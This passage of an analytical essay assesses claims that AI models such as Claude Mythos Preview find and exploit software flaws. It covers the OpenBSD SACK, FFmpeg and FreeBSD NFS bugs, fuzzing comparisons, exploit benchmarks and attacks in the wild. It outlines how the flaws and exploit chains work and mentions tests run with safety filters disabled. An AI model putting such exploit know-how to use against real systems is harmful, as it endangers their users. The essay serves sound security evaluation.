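But TCP's numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. Suppose the hole starts at 2 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 4 o'clock. Going the shorter way round, 9 o'clock comes both before 2 and after 4. Legitimate TCP numbers are never that far apart, but the missing check lets an attacker send one that is.

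To find this bug by chance, a fuzzer would first have to open a TCP connection and get it into a state with only one hole. It would then have to pick a sequence number from a narrow band about halfway around the number range from those in use. In the 20-byte example, at most about ten of the 4.3 billion possible numbers would work, although the band is wider when the gap is larger. Coverage feedback would give little guidance, because each comparison comes out both true and false in ordinary traffic and only the combination of results is new. A fuzzer designed for TCP could try distant numbers on purpose, but only if its designer thought to include them.

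Of the five flaws, the one in OpenBSD is the best evidence that a model found something skilled people had missed. OpenBSD is known for its security, and each of the mistakes behind the flaw looks harmless on its own. An attacker could use the flaw only to cause a crash, but could do so remotely and repeatedly.

### One flaw in a thousand runs

Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about 1,000 runs. The search cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

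The full cost is a fairer measure. An average run cost less than $20. If "several dozen" means about 40, roughly one run in 25 produced a finding, so each finding cost up to about $500 on average. The SACK flaw was the most critical of them, so the typical finding was less serious. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others were real vulnerabilities or how many the OpenBSD developers accepted.

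Anthropic had Claude rank the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, starting with the most promising. The thousand runs were therefore not all attempts at the same problem, and we don't know how many looked at the TCP code. This means we can't work out how reliably Mythos Preview finds this flaw, whereas Heelan could do so for o3 on the ksmbd flaw. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, a second search of the same size would miss it about 37 per cent of the time.

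The search may still have been a reasonable investment, since a company could easily spend $20,000 on a few weeks of a specialist's time. But nobody has reported what human auditing or purpose-built fuzzing of the same files would have found for the same money, so the cost alone doesn't show that the model was better.

### FFmpeg and the five million hits

H.264, a very common video format, divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into numbered slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge between two blocks, it uses a table of slice numbers to check whether they belong to the same slice. The table stores each number in 16 bits, so the largest it can hold is 65,535. FFmpeg also uses 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice.

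This works as long as no slice has that number. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, but FFmpeg set no upper limit. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last slice in a frame with 65,536 of them is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position outside the picture as part of that slice and writes a few bytes outside its allocated memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

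When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. News sites such as PiunikaWeb (2026) repeated the figure. A test that runs the line while decoding slice number 3, for example, cannot trigger the flaw, so the figure is not a count of failed attempts to find it.

Five million hits may also be equivalent to only about 600 frames, or 25 seconds, of high-definition video. Anthropic doesn't say which line it means or where the count comes from. If it means the line that compares slice numbers, FFmpeg runs that line at least once for most blocks, and a high-definition frame has 8,160 blocks.

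To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have had to put 65,536 slices in one frame. Each slice needs its own header, so the file must be large. A size limit of 100 kilobytes would leave less than two bytes per slice, and a fuzzer with that limit could run forever without triggering the flaw. Coverage feedback doesn't help much either, because each extra slice runs the same code again. AFL counts repeats only roughly and treats 128 the same as 65,536.

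Still, fuzzers did miss this flaw. OSS-Fuzz had already found 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg by May 2017, according to Google (2017), so people had been fuzzing the program seriously for about nine years. They missed the flaw because of the kind of input needed to trigger it, and more years of the same fuzzing would probably not have found it.

### Why bugs survive

The five flaws survived for different reasons, and only some of those reasons suggest that the flaw was deep.

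| Flaw | What the input has to do | Likely reason fuzzers missed it | What a human reader needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGIF | Fill the code table with almost no repeats | Rare state | Knowledge of LZW |
| Ghostscript | Reach the unfixed code with a bad value | Unclear | The earlier fix |
| OpenSC | Meet many conditions, then supply long text | Fuzzers seldom reached the line | Patience to check each strcat |
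| OpenBSD | Leave one hole, then confirm from the far side of the dial | Rare state | To connect two harmless-looking mistakes |
| FFmpeg | Put 65,536 slices in one frame | Rare state, large file | To notice that a counter can outgrow its table |

Some bugs survive because no fuzzing harness reaches them, as with the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, an entry in the disclosure ledger, describes another in FFmpeg. The program reads one byte before the start of a buffer, but only when it copies subtitles from a Matroska video into a particular output format. A harness that only decodes files would never run that code. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* treats harnesses themselves as possible points of failure. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes that even mature projects enrolled in continuous fuzzing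 for years can contain serious vulnerabilities.

A fuzzer can also catch some bugs that don't cause a crash, if its harness checks the program's answers. For example, Google reported that OSS-Fuzz had found an arithmetic error in OpenSSL in 2017. But someone has to define the right answer first, which is difficult for rules such as who may delete a photo. All five of Anthropic's examples can cause a crash or a memory error, so we can't learn much from them about logic flaws, where fuzzers are weakest and a model's ability to read code might help most.

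Often, though, nobody has tested the software thoroughly, and even programs with a reputation for being well tested can contain many bugs. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor described adding the two image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. People had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one experienced researcher thought the easy bugs were gone. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425.

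We should expect any new method to find many bugs when it is first applied to old code, so a large number of early finds doesn't show that the bugs were hard to find. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. Many of the bugs existed before the projects joined OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzing found a lot of them early on. Changes in coverage also led to new finds.

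Much of the world's software has not had even that first round of fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) listed 4,245 widely used C and C++ projects and found that only 311 of them, or 7.3 per cent, were in OSS-Fuzz.

Their own search used simple programs to pick out suspicious code and a small model to rank the results. Stronger models and people then checked the best leads and confirmed 187 memory-safety findings. In a group of projects that were almost all outside OSS-Fuzz, 20.1 per cent of the high-ranked leads survived the first check, compared with 4 to 12 per cent in earlier rounds on the most widely used projects. They found nothing in the mature, heavily fuzzed code they tried, including cryptography and font software.

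All 187 findings could be zero-days in the usual sense, but most are probably better described as unreported than as deep. Simple pattern searches mostly determined where to look. The ranking model scored only 0.56 at telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The case for scepticism

Anthropic chose its examples, and called the ones it described in April "particularly interesting". It had little choice but to keep most of the others secret, because by then maintainers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Still, it makes sense to treat the OpenBSD flaw as one of the best results of a large search, not a typical one.

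Some of the other finds came from fuzzing. Anthropic's ledger entry *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a memory error in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders that a "fuzzer-generated" audio stream triggers. The maintainers may not have known about the bug, but fuzzers were apparently able to find it.

Many finds are also variants of known bugs. De Wachter and colleagues found that their most reliable source of real findings was incomplete fixes, where a developer adds a check in one place but forgets a similar place. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example from V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Big Sleep had found a flaw in one of V8's compilers, but a flaw with the same root cause remained in another compiler until a different AI system, AFuzz, found it. Since even a capable AI system can overlook a close relative of a bug it has just reported, the fact that earlier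 searchers missed a bug is fairly weak evidence that it was hard to find.

Carlini and colleagues accept part of this. They wrote in April that there are "only so many classes of vulnerabilities" and that most human researchers also reuse known techniques. This is a good defence of the work's value, because a missing bounds check can be as dangerous as an ingenious flaw. But finding a missing bounds check is weaker evidence that models can find bugs that people can't.

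#### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, the security company that reported an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, also questioned whether the work needed an expensive model. In April 2026 its researcher Stanislav Fort gave code from Anthropic's examples to eight small, cheap models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight recognised a serious overflow in the code that FreeBSD uses to share files over a network. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses code to examine, checks the results and works with maintainers.

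However, the FreeBSD flaw is a straightforward overflow, and Fort's results for the OpenBSD flaw were much more mixed. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the whole chain of mistakes in one attempt, and Kimi K2 got most of it. The other six missed important parts, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust to such scenarios".

A further test cast doubt on the FreeBSD result as well. After a reader pointed out that one small model still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but wrongly reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. Reporting a flaw in both versions isn't evidence that a model can tell them apart, even if it describes the original flaw accurately. Fort acknowledged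 this and argued that it makes the system around the model more important.

#### Who chooses the function?

The main objection to Fort's test is that he gave the models the right function and told them about its role, including that one of the lengths came from the network. The models did not have to search a whole operating system, so, as Fort said, he had not tested discovery from start to finish.

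Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured some of the difference. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, giving them first the whole file and then only the function containing the flaw. Each model had eight attempts at each task.

None of the 40 attempts with the whole OpenBSD file fully explained the flaw. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus came closest. It mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw all eight times. Given only the function, Opus identified at least two of the flaw's three parts in every attempt, but all three only once. It usually found the missing check and the crash but not the subtle wraparound that connects them.

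The FreeBSD results also improved sharply when the models received only the function instead of the whole file. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from identifying the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts to doing so in all eight, and Opus 4.6 went from none to eight. With the whole file, though, Opus 4.6 often reached the right function after first naming a different bug.

So narrowing the code to one function removes much of the difficulty. But Semgrep's test doesn't show that these models could never find the flaws on their own. Eight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 31 per cent, and Anthropic needed a large search to find the OpenBSD flaw. Mythos Preview could also run the program to check suspected flaws, while Semgrep only asked its models to find the vulnerability in the file.

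AISLE later responded with a tool that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD overflow using very small models, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some new bugs it had found. This is a reasonable answer for the FreeBSD overflow, which is the simpler flaw. To show the same for a flaw like the OpenBSD one, AISLE would need to report how often small models find it in a full scan and how many false alarms someone has to reject.

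De Wachter and colleagues tested how well their system chooses the right code to examine, using 75 known vulnerabilities in old versions of the software. Their search programs flagged the faulty function in only 29 cases, and limits on the number of candidates per project reduced that to 18. The small model then ranked 16 of those 18 among the top 25 candidates for their project, compared with about 11 expected from random ordering. Most of the misses therefore happened before the model saw the code.

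On balance, Fort is right that small models can recognise many flaws once the search has been narrowed, and simple programs can do some of that narrowing. His argument is strongest for ordinary overflows in code that few people have checked. It is much less convincing for the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the small models analysed incorrectly even when he gave them the code containing it.

### Models and fuzzers on the same code

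The best test would give a model and a fuzzer the same code, harnesses and budget, then count the previously unknown flaws each found. The studies from 2025 and 2026 meet only some of these conditions. The fuzzing baseline for DARPA's contest came fairly close, but it used planted flaws.

Models have no clear advantage if they only take over the fuzzer's job of altering inputs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) compared several open models in this role with AFL++, a newer version of AFL, and found that none consistently beat it. The models were fairly small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

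Language models do better when they write tests that reflect what the code is for. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) ran model-written tests and OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers for three hours each, and the model-written tests reached more code in most of the libraries. The advantage was clearest in software whose input must follow a strict structure, such as the JSON data format. But OSS-Fuzz normally runs continuously, so three hours is a very short comparison, and the CGIF and FFmpeg flaws show that testing can reach code without finding its bugs.

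*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find bugs that were already known. Three Claude models received the source code and a fuzzing harness for each of 77 bugs, many of which earlier AI-assisted systems or OSS-Fuzz had found. The models could submit inputs to the harness but could not fuzz it. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 60 of the 77 challenges, though some of these crashes may have come from bugs other than the intended ones, because any valid crash counted. None of the models caused a crash in 13 challenges, including three of the four that used the XML library libxml2, so models also miss bugs that other methods have found.

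*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on new flaws in fuzzed software. The researchers ran AI agents on the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, which together had 1,748 programs to test. The agents got the code but no hint about where a flaw might be. Agents using GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven previously unknown vulnerabilities. Agents using GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 such vulnerabilities. Four vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the two runs found 25 in total.

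Wang and colleagues found another nine unreported flaws by accident, bringing the total to 34. They had asked agents to reproduce old vulnerabilities, and 759 of the resulting inputs also crashed versions in which developers had fixed the original flaw. Thirty-five of those inputs still crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced them to the nine unreported flaws. Some of the other crashes revealed 18 incomplete fixes.

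The nine accidental finds had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. The projects already had fuzzing harnesses, and the agents triggered the flaws through programs built for testing, so fuzzers probably didn't miss them for lack of a harness. This is fairly strong evidence that models can find flaws that years of continuous fuzzing have missed. But Wang and colleagues didn't run a fuzzer alongside the agents, and a few of the 34 could have duplicated OSS-Fuzz reports that were still private.

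GPT-5 found only 22 flaws in 1,748 programs, but models have since improved a great deal. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported running newer models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of Anthropic's five categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Anthropic did not say how many separate bugs these were or how many the maintainers already knew about, so the figures are better for comparing models with each other than with fuzzers.

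Other researchers have used models to improve fuzzing. *FuzzingBrain V2*, a successor to the contest system, combined the two methods on 19 OSS-Fuzz projects and found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had confirmed 26. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), Quartet-Fuzz used models to write better harnesses. It produced 42 reports, of which 40 were correct. The researchers then took 14 fuzzers that had found no crashes and gave them new starting inputs aimed at particular parts of the code. These fuzzers found five more bugs, at a cost of about $500 in model use.

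## Can the flaws be exploited, and have attackers used them?

Most of the evidence so far consists of crashes and memory errors. These alone don't show that an attacker could cause harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Until early 2026, language models rarely got much further than causing such errors. Some newer models do, at least in tests. Attackers have used at least three flaws that people found with AI tools.

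### What separates a crash from an exploit

In the login example, the attacker succeeded at once because the extra character happened to overwrite the administrator flag. More often, an overflow overwrites data that is of no use to the attacker, and the program keeps running or crashes. A working exploit therefore often combines several bugs, such as one that lets the attacker read memory and another that lets them change it.

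The attacker must also get past the system's defences, which often include random memory addresses, browser sandboxes and "stack canaries". A stack canary is a secret value placed in memory where an overflow would overwrite it before reaching sensitive data. If the value changes, the program stops.

Even a reliable exploit is useless if the attacker can't reach the faulty code. The code may belong to a module that few people load, or it may run only after a user has logged in. To judge a claim that a model "exploited" a flaw, we therefore need to know which defences were on and whether the software was set up as people normally use it.

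### Firefox without its sandbox

In early 2026 Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox and asked it to write exploits for them. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. They ran the test several hundred times, spending about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. They concluded that the model was much better at finding these bugs than exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

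Carlini and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, using the flaws from Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a major step towards an exploit. The researchers didn't report the total number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate.

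Mythos Preview must also have exploited some flaws more than once, because the figure of 181 exceeds the 112 reports Anthropic had sent Mozilla in total. The experiment doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used.

Both models attacked a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages. It lacked the browser's process sandbox and some other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Firefox's full defences would have been effective against Opus 4.6's two exploits, although an attacker could combine such an exploit with a flaw that escapes the sandbox. Mozilla had also fixed all the JavaScript flaws before the second experiment. The increase from two exploits to 181 is strong evidence that the newer model was far better at writing exploits, but it does little to establish that Firefox users were in danger.

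In the same post, Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits they discuss work on a "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", but their footnote shows that this can't be true of the Firefox experiment.

### Ten takeovers from 7,000 entry points

In Anthropic's test of models on about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects, crashes rarely led to anything more serious. The researchers graded the worst crash each model produced at each entry point on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once, and neither went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

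Those ten were in separate programs with all available fixes installed, so the model was using flaws that developers had not yet repaired. They make up only about one in 60 of its roughly 600 crashes and one in 700 of the entry points, so counting every crash as an attack would greatly overstate the result. More than one run at each entry point would probably have raised the numbers.

### The FreeBSD file server

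CVE-2026-4747 is the best documented case in which a model found an unknown flaw and then turned it into a full attack. The flaw affects FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, when it shares files over a network using NFS. FreeBSD can use Kerberos, a login system common in large organisations, to check who is asking for a file. When the faulty code checks the signature on a request, it copies up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96.

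Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD kernel after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, and then wrote a working exploit. They gave it no help beyond an initial request to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. The exploit let an attacker without an account gain root access to the server.

The usual defences were missing. FreeBSD's compiler setting adds a canary only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this function stored its data as integers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the address at which it loads the kernel. Carlini and colleagues admitted that, from reading the code, they might have expected a canary to make the flaw unexploitable, which is a good argument for trying to exploit a flaw before rating it. Because the defences were missing, the exploit is little evidence of whether the model could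 defeat them.

#### Who was at risk?

The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) lists all supported versions as affected. But an attacker can exploit the kernel flaw only if the kgssapi.ko module is loaded and the attacker can send packets to the kernel's NFS file-sharing server. A library used by programs outside the kernel contained the same flaw, but the project knew of no program in FreeBSD's base system that exposed it.

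Carlini and colleagues' statement that an attacker could be "anywhere on the internet" is true only if the owner has exposed the file server to the internet. Many organisations keep such servers on an internal network.

The advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs to log in. Its description of the bug says the client does not have to authenticate first, but its summary of the impact refers to an "authenticated user". Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* gives a CVSS score of 8.8, which is consistent with the attacker needing an ordinary account. If no account is needed, the flaw's severity is critical instead of high. Anthropic's version, in which no account is needed, seems more likely to be right, because its exploit reportedly worked without one and this matches the advisory's description of the bug.

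#### What outsiders confirmed

The FreeBSD developers accepted that an attacker could run code in the kernel, and released a fix on 26 March 2026. They credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Carlini and colleagues report that an independent research company also got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, although a person had to guide it. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) lists two public exploit references. This evidence leaves little doubt that the flaw was exploitable, but the claim that Mythos Preview needed no human help still depends on Anthropic's account.

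Linux was a harder target. Mythos Preview found many memory-safety flaws in the kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defence. When the model started with an ordinary account on the machine, however, it gained root access in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

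The model could also write exploits for flaws that were already public. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known memory-safety flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail needed a permission that most hardened machines do not grant. One of them took less than a day and cost under $2,000 to produce. An attacker with a similar model could use a published fix to find the flaw, then attack people who have not yet installed the update.

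### What happened when outsiders set the test

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 give a better idea of how often models can write exploits. Both used flaws that developers had already fixed, so they did not test whether models could find new ones.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 flaws for *ExploitGym*: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel. They gave each model a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The model then had two hours to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have and retrieve a secret value, which changed each time. The researchers first ran the tests with defences such as address randomisation switched off, then repeated the successful attempts with them on.

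*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in V8 with its normal defences on. The models were given the fix for each flaw and had three attempts at each. The benchmark checked 16 separate steps, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, rather than recording only success or failure.

| Model | ExploitGym, defences off (of 898) | ExploitGym, defences on | ExploitBench, defences on (of 41) |
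|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On ExploitGym, the defences stopped more than 70 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited only 5 per cent of the 898 flaws. The rate for exploitable flaws could be higher, because an unknown number of the 898 may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview also continued to exploit more flaws after two hours when the researchers gave it six.

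The presence or absence of a crash can be a misleading sign of whether a bug is exploitable, as one of GPT-5.4's successes shows. A fuzzer had found a V8 bug that crashed only a special build for developers. In the normal version, the same input produced a harmless error message. With the defences turned off, GPT-5.4 still managed to use the bug to run its own code, but it could no longer do so when the researchers turned them back on.

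In V8, the models were also more successful with flaws reported by people than with those found by Google's fuzzers. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow or hard to exploit. If so, a large set of crashes found by an AI system may contain relatively few flaws that an attacker would want.

On ExploitBench, most models could trigger bugs but rarely or never managed to run their own code. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 bugs and gained some control inside V8's own sandbox in 12, but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 and ran its own code on one, and only when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview triggered 37, escaped V8's sandbox on 21 and ran its own code on 18.

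Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each. Three attempts at all 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, so the model's price is already competitive with human work. But Cheng and colleagues compare the top step to taking over a single browser tab. An attacker would still need another flaw to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

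These tests were not fully independent. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself in both, although Lee and Brumley verified the results of theirs. ExploitGym's co-authors included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academics among them designed the benchmark and its methods. The researchers had special access with safety filters switched off. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced its 120 successes with the same prompts.

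Groups other than Anthropic have also found that Mythos Preview is better at hacking than earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. The model still could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model "a major advance in exploit development".

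### Five attack chains in October

The limits that Anthropic described in April did not last long. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, the company presented five attacks that an unreleased research model had built by combining flaws:

| Target | What the attack achieved | What the victim had to do |
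|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran the attacker's code | Click once |
| Safari | A chain of browser exploits | Click once |
| Linux | Ran the attacker's code remotely | Nothing |
| Android | Got past the lock screen | |
| Windows | Remotely stopped the system from working | |

The Chrome attack matters most for the argument about defences. TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the attack combined four flaws and ran code outside the sandbox. The Firefox experiment had left out the sandbox escape. The Linux attack is almost as notable, since Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of its remote Linux flaws less than seven months earlier.

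These were laboratory tests. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that the flaws Anthropic reported now have patches, and TECH+ found no confirmed use of the flaws in real attacks. The five examples come from several months of work, so they are better evidence of what the model can do at its best than of how often it succeeds. They show that the obstacles were not permanent and that benchmark scores from May are a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year.

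### Two exploited flaws out of 442

If a flaw is simple enough, attackers can write the exploit without a model. VulnCheck compared its list of 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic with its own catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. By 9 November 2026 it had found two matches (0.45 per cent of the list), CVE-2026-26980 and CVE-2026-61500.

#### Ghost

CVE-2026-26980 is an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a system for publishing blogs and news sites. The flaw causes Ghost to treat text from a visitor as part of a command to its database. An attacker without an account can read anything in the database, including the key that controls the site. With that key, they can add malicious code to the site's pages.

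The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to find the flaw, and that Ghost's developers fixed it in February. The official record, MITRE's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), appeared on 20 February with a CVSS score of 9.4 (critical).

The attacks became known eleven weeks later. QiAnXin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* reports that researchers at the Chinese security company noticed tampered pages on 7 May. They had confirmed 156 affected sites by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May, when they also identified a new group of attackers. The attackers used the sites for "ClickFix" scams, which trick visitors into running harmful commands on their own computers.

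So the critical rating was justified, and finding the flaw helped every site that installed the update. Sites that didn't install it were worse off in one respect, because attackers could now read a public description of the flaw. We can't tell whether anyone would have found it as soon without Claude.

#### Rejetto HFS

VulnCheck identifies the other exploited flaw only by number, but it is almost certainly the one that *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) described in early October. Rejetto HFS lets people share files through a web page. The flaw, which Paganini called critical, let attackers bypass the login and run their own code on the server, and attackers were already using it.

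Both attacks used some of the simpler flaws Anthropic found, and neither resembles the elaborate memory exploits in its demonstrations. In both cases, an attacker without an account could target a program that people deliberately put on the internet.

#### Why only two?

The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. At that rate, they would have exploited about six of the 442. If each flaw had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of being exploited, the probability of two or fewer being exploited would be only about 5 per cent. The shortfall is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but a couple of newly discovered attacks would remove most of it.

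Some of the flaws may be of little use to attackers. The FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker full control of a server and has public exploit code, but VulnCheck does not list it as exploited. This is probably because few servers have both the required module and a file server that strangers can reach. In April, CVELogic put the chance of someone trying to exploit it within 30 days at 0.17 per cent. Flaws that only crash a program, or that work only inside a sandbox, are even less attractive.

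Prompt fixing probably helps prevent attacks too. Most of the early records on VulnCheck's list were for Firefox, which normally updates itself. A single Mozilla release fixed most of the bugs from Anthropic's first project for hundreds of millions of users. An attacker who read about one of these flaws would have found few people still running the faulty version. But Ghost's users had to update their own sites, and hundreds had not done so after eleven weeks. Anthropic also usually waits 45 days before publishing details, which gives attackers less information while users update.

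Another possibility is that attackers haven't had time to exploit the flaws. Most of Anthropic's 442 records are less than seven months old, and some are only weeks old. But this would explain the gap only if the flaws behind the 1.4 per cent figure had been public for longer on average.

Finally, VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody has noticed. Tampering with 700 websites is hard to hide, but a spy who uses a browser flaw against a few people may go undetected for years. And nobody could match an attack to one of the many flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

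The first two explanations seem the strongest because they fit what we know about which flaws attackers used. If they are right, the rate is low because most of these flaws were unattractive to attackers or quickly closed. The flaws may still have been dangerous when Claude found them.

### Copy Fail

VulnCheck's figure covers only Anthropic's finds and so excludes a Linux flaw that attackers started using almost at once. The flaw, CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, had been in the kernel since 2017. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*, Taeyang Lee found it with Xint Code, an AI tool for analysing source code. Lee works for Theori, the company behind the third-placed team in DARPA's contest. AI helped find the flaw, but an experienced researcher was using the tool.

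Copy Fail lets someone who can already run code on a machine gain root access. It is a logic flaw in the kernel's encryption code, so the attacker doesn't have to win a struggle over memory addresses. UCLA (2026), in a warning to its staff and students, gave this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the Linux security team |
| 1 April | Developers add a fix to the main Linux code |
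| 22 April | The flaw receives a CVE number |
| 29 April | Theori's findings become public |
| Within 24 hours | A working exploit appears on GitHub |
| 30 April | UCLA notes reports of attacks |

The exploit worked reliably on every version of Linux that testers tried, according to UCLA. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and told federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

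How much damage the attackers did is less clear. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was "already in the wild" and that the flaw put cloud systems at risk. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* also described active attacks. But SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had seen only limited use, mostly people testing the published code, and that CISA had given no details of the attacks it knew about.

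It took eleven weeks for anyone to notice attackers using the Ghost flaw, but only about a day for Copy Fail. The most obvious reason is that Copy Fail had a public exploit, which anyone with an account on an unpatched machine could download and run. Its CVSS score was 7.8, which is "high" rather than "critical", because an attacker needs access to the machine first. But on a server that many customers share, each of them may already have that access.

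## Do maintainers agree with the severity ratings?

Maintainers have called far fewer of the flaws in Anthropic's disclosure ledger serious than Claude has. Gaps in what raters know affect these ratings, as they do for a flaw like Copy Fail, where someone who sees only the code can't know whether a machine has one user or many customers who share it.

### Who rates a flaw

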